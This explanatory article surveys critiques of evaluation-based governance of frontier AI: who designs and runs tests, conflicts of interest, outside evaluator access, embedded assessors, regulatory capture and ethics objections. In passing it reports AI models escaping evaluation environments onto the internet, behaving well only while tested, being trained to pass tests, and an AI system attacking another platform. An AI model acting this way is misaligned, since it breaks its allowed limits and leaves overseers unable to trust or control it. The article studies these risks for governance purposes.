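# Political and institutional critiques of evaluation-based governance of frontier AI

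## What is evaluation-based governance, and who runs the tests?

Evaluation-based governance is an approach to AI safety in which rules or promises tie decisions about training, safeguards or release to test results. It applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and its result serves as evidence about risk. A company might promise to hold back any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that can prevent that use, and someone then has to test whether the model has that ability.

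*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed plan for evaluation-based governance. Developers already tested their models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The paper proposed adding tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so employees of the companies under test played a large part in designing the scheme. Few people elsewhere had worked closely with such models in 2023, so this is not in itself an argument against the scheme, but it helps explain why the objections are so often about power rather than technique.

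### Two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that a user, or the model itself, could use to cause extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine such abilities, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and runs copies of itself on rented computers. A few of these tests existed when they wrote. ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

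An alignment evaluation measures propensity: whether the model would actually use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown, seeking power or colluding with other AI systems. The paper predicted that these tests would be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. Testers need grounds for thinking that good behaviour holds across a very wide range of settings, including ones they have not thought of. The paper therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

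The blueprint deliberately excludes structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also excludes harms from models that perform important tasks badly, on the grounds that existing kinds of test are more relevant to those harms.

### How results are meant to reach decisions

Test results are supposed to inform decisions about training, deployment, transparency and security. Before a large training run, a developer tests smaller models to try to forecast what the bigger one will be able to do, then repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run while it changes its methods or settles for a weaker model. For deployment, the results go into a risk assessment that covers whether to release the model and with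 what guardrails. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and developers update their models. Transparency means reporting results to other developers, regulators, outside researchers or the public. Security means guarding a risky model against theft and insiders, and isolating it from the systems it runs on.

Shevlane and colleagues write that risk assessments "inform (or bind)" a company's decisions, and much of the political dispute is about which of the two they should do. If an assessment only informs the decision, the company may release the model despite a bad result. Making the assessment binding requires someone with the authority to enforce it. Shevlane and colleagues expected that in "mature governance regimes" a risky training run could need the approval of an outside auditor or regulator, and they asked policymakers to make external audits mandatory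 for highly capable models.

The paper says there is "no substitute" for company testers, who know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders get through an API (the interface through which customers send requests to a model). Outside researchers and independent auditors add to this work, but the paper describes their "ecosystem" as under-developed.

The paper also acknowledges that testing can miss dangers. Some depend on the world the model enters, and nobody can list every route to disaster in advance. Testers may also fail to draw out abilities a model already has. GPT-3, for example, had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test could behave well for as long as the test lasts. Other abilities emerge only at larger scale, so tests on small models give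 no warning. Developers could also train a model to pass, by accident or by design, which the paper compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The paper concludes that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and warns that too much faith in good results could lead companies to release risky models. Krywko has since reported, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

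Running the tests can do damage too. The extreme case would be a badly managed self-proliferation test that ends in actual proliferation. By 2026 milder versions had occurred. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from evaluation environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own.

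### One model, four decision points

Suppose that a company has just trained a model and suspects that it is good at breaking into computer networks. The company's published policy contains a threshold: if a model can attack a defended corporate network from start to finish without expert help, the company will add strong safeguards against misuse before release. (The company and the numbers here are invented.)

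To turn that sentence into a test, someone has to build a simulated network, choose the tools the model may use, set a time limit and define success. Depending on how hard they make the network, almost any recent model would cross the threshold, or none would.

Someone then runs the test, and on the standard settings the model fails all ten attempts. After a week's work on its instructions and tools, it succeeds in two out of ten. A tester with two days and ordinary customer access would probably have reported no successes.

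People may interpret the result of two out of ten differently. The company's analysts might point out that the simulated network had no human defenders, so real attacks would fail more often. An outside expert might reply that real attackers can try a thousand times. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the model "can" attack a network.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model with safeguards, restrict it to vetted customers, delay it, or rewrite the threshold. It may be making this decision a week before a rival's launch.

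| Decision point | The question in the example | Who answers it unless a rule or contract provides otherwise | How an outsider could take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | What counts as a defended network, and as success? | The company | Write the test, or keep part of it secret from the company |
| Running | How hard do testers try to bring out the ability? | The company | Test the model directly, with enough time and access |
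| Interpretation | Does two out of ten cross the threshold? | The company | Publish a separate judgement |
| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or change the rule? | The company's leadership | Withhold approval, if the law gives that power |

Different organisations can control these points. An organisation that runs the company's own test, on the company's terms, influences only one of them, and readers may not be able to tell which one from a press release about "independent testing".

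### The testers and the terms

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models, regardless of who pays them or grants them access. METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, focuses on deception and on models that pursue hidden aims. The UK and US governments also test models, through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the standards agency NIST. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements with the companies and had no power to stop a release.

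An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. People often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but an auditor may never prompt the model. The auditor might instead read logs and interview staff to find out whether the company ran the tests it described and acted on the results.

Critics of evaluation-based governance make two charges that are easy to confuse. Safety-washing is using safety work or safety language to look responsible without a matching reduction in risk. Regulatory capture is steering rules or regulators towards the interests of those they are meant to control. A company can safety-wash even where there are no rules or regulators to capture.

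### What binds companies in December 2026

European rules go furthest on outside testing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the accompanying Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how a company can show that it complies. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. They may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through risk assessment, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

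California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not outside testing. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the law appears to allow them to report no involvement. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. However, they must follow the framework they have written, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped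 the clause. Much now depends on how the state implements the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, the act closely follows California's law and, like that law, does not require an outside test. It exempts universities doing academic research.

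The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified benchmarking process and a framework under which developers may have to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The government would therefore design at least some of the tests, while companies would still decide whether to release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

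Then came the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which also goes by the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The two-page text contains four commitments, which Mascellino sets out:

- internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
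- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking any of its four commitments and creates no new regulatory requirement. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, a gap that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a "giant loophole" (her firm sells such assessments). The auditor examines whether the controls work, but none of the commitments makes a model's release depend on the result.

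The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also a little odd, because an audit needs criteria and the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due.

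The administration defends this approach partly on economic grounds. Trump praised the executives for a technology that he said would bring "unbelievable growth", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that spending on data centres had already sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. Trump also argued that the companies have a motive to restrain themselves, telling reporters that they "understand that they have to self-police" and calling the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord leaves room for legislation, with a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, so a defender can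 present it as a trial run for rules that nobody yet knows how to write well.

Shevlane and colleagues' point about inside knowledge gives this position some technical support, at least for running tests. It gives less support for letting the company decide on release, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The signatories also faced pressure beyond moral obligation. In June the same administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access, a step that the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. A company that signed a voluntary promise three months later had reasons to keep it that are not in the text, but those reasons depend on what officials choose to do and give an outside evaluator no say.

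## Do AI companies grade themselves, and do outside tests change what they do?

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. A bad result can delay a launch, add the cost of stronger safeguards or give regulators a reason to step in, while rivals go on selling. This interest can affect the results even if nobody lies, because testers make many small choices and can pick the convenient option each time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of a test planned for ten trials, three of which fail for technical reasons. Everyone else at the company is ready to launch, so the testers report five trials instead of rerunning the test. Employees can object, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI expose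 the risks of self-policing.

A conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. Companies also have reasons to find dangers before their customers do, and they sometimes publish results that make them look bad.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model, its tests and its safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across different developers' cards, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small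 set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

So companies do run most of the tests they cite. But the 68% is a count that weights a short quiz the same as a month of expert work, so it doesn't measure how far a release decision rested on the company's own tests. It also reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose, and developers write the cards.

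Shared funding also creates a political problem. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators have the same funders as the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. Leicht supports evaluations but thinks opponents will use these links to attack them.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

In its April 2025 report on its o3 model, OpenAI drew a conclusion that its test results don't support. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats, a level of ability it classed as high risk, but concluded that o3 had not reached that level. It based this conclusion on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, meaning that strong models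 were starting to score too high for the test to tell them apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

OpenAI didn't explain which scores would have changed its conclusion. That conclusion may still have been right, since answering written questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. But the argument would then depend on the gap between the tests and real laboratory work, and readers can't judge the size of that gap from the published scores.

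Scores also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, performance on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests could not support that conclusion. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the software around a model, which controls how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes, can change key aspects of its performance.

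There is partial evidence on whether reporting has improved since. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and records whether each comes with the details needed to reproduce it. Both the developer and a third party had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these cases, the developers' entries filled in none of the basic reproducibility fields, and the third parties' entries filled in 16.6% on average. Most combinations in the collection (98.2%) had results from only one party, so very few can be cross-checked.

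These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, and a fully reproducible test may still not support the safety claim a company bases on it. Companies also have a decent reason to withhold some details of biological tests. The clearer change since 2025 is that outsiders have begun to examine the reasoning as well as the scores. Examples include METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and two rounds of risk assessment exercises from 2026.

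### What companies do with outside findings

Better tests would achieve little if companies ignored them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies had responded to outside tests. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

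Most of these findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

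Under the strict coding rule, a response counts only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose a university team shows that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, and the company then adds a filter. If the company announces only "improved safeguards" without crediting the team's report, the finding goes into the 86%.

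The figure is therefore an upper bound on inaction, and the true figure may be much lower. A company might fix a problem without saying so because describing the fix would help attackers, or because its lawyers don't want it to admit to a hazard. It might have already found the problem itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. Non-disclosure terms could also keep an exchange between evaluator and developer private. For the 25 findings that did get a response, we know only that the company documented a measure, not whether it worked.

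Outside work has sometimes changed a company's practice. OpenAI, for example, widened its internal monitoring after an outside review. Nobody knows how many similar changes went unannounced, but the Belfer Center study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a serious finding, which is a weakness in a system meant to let outsiders check.

Governments did little more. The study documents policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, only one of which involved binding action. Companies currently have no general duty to respond to adverse findings from outside. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes.

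### Who lets the evaluators in?

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to access a model has a reason not to annoy the company. METR labels its model reports according to whether the developer took part. Its reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are labeled "Partnership", while its report on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models is labeled "No company involvement". The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can test the models without asking, while evaluators of closed models have to negotiate access.

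Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. (Casper is also one of this paper's authors.) The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out practices among the forum's member companies, similarly says that outside assessment can build confidence in safety claims and add methodological independence "where appropriate". In both cases, the company decides what is appropriate unless someone else defines it.

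AI companies have let outsiders test their models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of areas including autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. But METR, an outside evaluator, describes its partnerships partly as trials of how third-party evaluation could work, and its chief executive told an interviewer that its work up to then had not provided "meaningful oversight". One reason was that non-disclosure agreements left METR without formal authorisation to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

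Publication rights have since improved. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell where the published evidence was incomplete. The paper recommends guarantees that developers cannot block publication. It also warns that exit clauses might persuade more companies to take part but would let them prevent adverse findings from being published.

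Staff ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to assess. METR's chief executive formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist has led teams at frontier companies. Critics argue that evaluators who share employers, friends and career prospects with company staff will tend to worry about the same failures and overlook the same ones. Some also say insiders have told them that evaluators fear losing access if they speak out publicly, but this evidence is second-hand and anonymous.

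Defenders answer that very few people understand these systems, and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. They would rather judge evaluators by what they publish than by whom they used to work with. This is fair to individuals but less convincing as a defence of the whole arrangement, because outsiders can't see the findings that an evaluator softened or never pursued. Both sides could accept rules on moving between employers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces its November 2026 pilots, includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

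### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Those pilots are the most ambitious attempt so far to give outsiders an inside view of OpenAI. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can look at training records and internal use.

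In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September with a pledge of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of what OpenAI and the assessors disclosed about the work:

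| Assessor | What it examines | Scope and output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a public report |
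| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The four are not equally independent. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly said no. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desk space.

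Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is awkward because much of the point of embedding is to see what happens before release. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version of the report, and Transluce will publish a record of which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

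Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from requesting redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, though it may request them for confidential information, including evidence. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a planned test, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

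Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well discourage employees with serious complaints from speaking up.

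OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The access goes beyond what outside testers normally get, but Transluce writes that it is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilots, which are voluntary. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's earlier, stronger pledge as a sign of retreat.

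Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and in early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Apollo was able to complain in public while the pilot was running, which counts against the claim that evaluators never dare to criticise their hosts, but it couldn't widen its access by complaining.

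### Do evaluations put the burden of proof on the public?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that giving evaluators more access would not solve the problem, because they regard the whole evaluation project as harmful. They argue that finding a dangerous ability reduces risk only if someone then restricts the model, and that evaluators have planned around rules that would require such restrictions. In their view, those rules don't exist, and evaluations take up money and talent that could have gone into getting them adopted.

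The campaigners also object that, under evaluation, companies carry on unless someone else demonstrates that a particular model is dangerous. They conclude that companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Evaluators can't prove a model safe. The UK institute states that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". The safety-washing charge is that a company can still display its outside testers as partners, and the public may take the testers' silence about extinction as reassurance, even if every evaluator is honest.

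Defenders of evaluation have answered each step. Laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and defenders say that evaluators' work helped to get such laws passed and taken seriously. The burden of proof already rested on the public before anyone ran an evaluation, because companies may generally do what the law doesn't forbid. Defenders draw a comparison with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers once sold more or less what they liked. By 1962 they had to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, but that took a public disaster as well as decades of earlier, weaker rules. Lawmakers also find it easier to require a test that already exists than to create a regulator and rely on it to invent one.

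The campaigners overstate the legal point, since companies that sign the EU's code do commit to outside testing, with exceptions. They are closer to the truth about consequences, since the Belfer Center study contains only one case of binding action despite more than three years of published findings. This doesn't settle whether evaluation makes regulation less likely or more likely, because nobody can observe how lawmakers would have acted without the tests. Some evidence favours the defenders of evaluation. NPR reported that a November 2026 assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation. Even people sympathetic to the campaigners have complained that they don't show how working with companies makes useful laws less likely.

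Leicht worries instead that alarming results can be good publicity, which would give companies a reason to promote them rather than hide them. A test showing that a model can scheme and plan also suggests that its developer is on the way to human-level AI, and a model that is dangerous at hacking is presumably good at programming. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. A company perhaps gains most from a model that looks very powerful but falls just short of the threshold for costly safeguards. OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" fits that description, although this doesn't show that OpenAI chose its words to gain that advantage.

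People also learn to ignore repeated alarms. If evaluators publish worrying results, the company releases the model anyway and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite the episode the next time. Leicht argues that if a result means a model is dangerous now, evaluators should demand that the company stop. If it only indicates where the technology is heading, which is what Leicht believed about the models of the time, they should present it less dramatically. He suggests that the evaluators or some neutral body should turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. Evaluators have been wary of this because it requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can provide.

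## Who decides which risks are tested, and are present harms left out?

Someone has to choose which dangers to test for, but people rarely notice that choice because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to dispute. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left structural risks out of their plan. The Belfer Center study criticized companies, but it counted a finding as adverse only if it could matter under the companies' own safety frameworks, so a finding that a model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names would probably not have counted.

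Anyone who regulates AI by risk has to decide whom the risk threatens and how much of it is tolerable. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that these decisions are judgements about whose interests matter, and that they can exclude marginalised groups before any risk is measured.

### Company tests described as standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, ask how companies came to have so much say over these judgements, and begin their answer with the word "standard". In the sense they borrow from NIST, a standard is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts in the subject develop and a recognised body usually approves. Most industries agree on a standard first and then test whether a product meets it. AI companies tend to start by writing and running a test, then publish the score and describe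 the result as if it were based on an agreed standard. OpenAI, for example, has described its child-safety work as "creating industry-wide standards to protect children".

According to Abdu and Jacobs, this way of talking moves authority from legislation to evaluation, and from specialists in civil rights, privacy and consumer protection to specialists in AI. If a test is as good as a standard, its author must be as qualified as a standards body, so a company that writes a test for election misinformation starts to look like an authority on elections.

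Suppose a company wants to show that its model treats job applicants fairly. Its engineers might count how often the model writes stereotyped sentences. A discrimination lawyer would more likely ask whether employers who use the model select different groups at different rates, and a model could do well on the engineers' test but badly on the lawyer's. The lawyer would also have to choose between competing goals. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that hiring systems need separate measures of accuracy, equal selection rates and stability across different applicants, and that these goals often conflict. Knowing how a language model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide which goal should take priority.

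AI evaluations resemble standards in some respects. Most standards are also voluntary, yet they influence markets and sometimes appear in laws and court decisions. Companies have long used them for marketing, and critics have long complained that industry dominates the committees that write them. Around the 1980s, small groups of firms began writing standards among themselves to avoid slow negotiation with everyone else.

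The International Organization for Standardization has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and procedures for handling objections, but AI evaluation has nothing similar. New tests appear constantly and experts disagree about which to use for which purpose, so a company can pick the tests that suit it.

Abdu and Jacobs are more persuasive about how companies talk than about what effect it has. Their main example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with testing for aircraft and cars, and that it needed funding. They read this as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the centre. But the methods were immature, and Amodei was asking for money to make a testing regime work. The essay doesn't identify any law that legislators weakened because they mistook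 a benchmark for a standard. California's SB 53 is perhaps a better example than Amodei's testimony, since it gives legal force to frameworks that companies write themselves, although elected legislators chose that design.

Abdu and Jacobs want real standards to come before the tests, with procedures that include people affected by AI and experts in the harm concerned. They don't reject evaluation, but they doubt that making evaluations look more like standards would help by itself, because it could give them even more unearned authority.

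### Three charges of capture

"Capture" can refer to at least three complaints in this debate, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-supported claim is that companies write the measures. As described earlier, developers run most of the tests they cite, and their employees helped design the whole approach. This gives companies the opportunity to steer the agenda, but doesn't prove that they have used it. Some of the proof comes from interviews with model developers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). One interviewee said that companies run social impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

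The charge that incumbents use safety rules against smaller rivals has much weaker support. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful corporations may back complicated standards to make it more expensive for competitors to enter a market, but they draw on the history of other technologies. The AI rules described earlier fit the charge poorly. California's heavier duties fall on the largest developers, the White House accord covers only its signatories, and Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, is itself a large company. The charge would be more plausible if governments required all developers to undergo expensive outside tests. It would also apply to rules that critics of the industry favour. Reuel and colleagues warn that duties to report on social harms could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in poorer countries.

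A government evaluator could avoid both problems, but it may answer to politicians. The US centre that tests frontier models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, promising it would be "pro-innovation, pro-science". In April 2026 the administration hired and fired a director within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

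In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

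ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent head. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress asked why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report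 on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued US leadership.

None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders can't tell while the reports are unpublished. Political control also differs from capture by industry. The export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that an evaluator controlled by this administration could be too harsh on a company as well as too lenient.

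The critics also want different things. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Abdu and Jacobs complain that technical experts have already taken over questions that belong to politics. Both sides could get much of what they want if elected bodies decided what to test for and evaluators could publish their findings without permission. The AP draws a comparison with the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

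### The ethics critics' case

The researchers who object most strongly to the focus on extreme risk mostly come from AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" in a well-known 2021 paper, replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and neglected the fact that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a vast scale, flooding the public sphere with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and argued that the people who build a system are responsible for it, not the system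 itself.

In "AI safety on whose terms?", published in Science in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. This objection would stand even if the extreme risks were real. Even if engineers made a powerful system do exactly what its owner wants, everyone else would still have reason to ask who the owner is and what they want.

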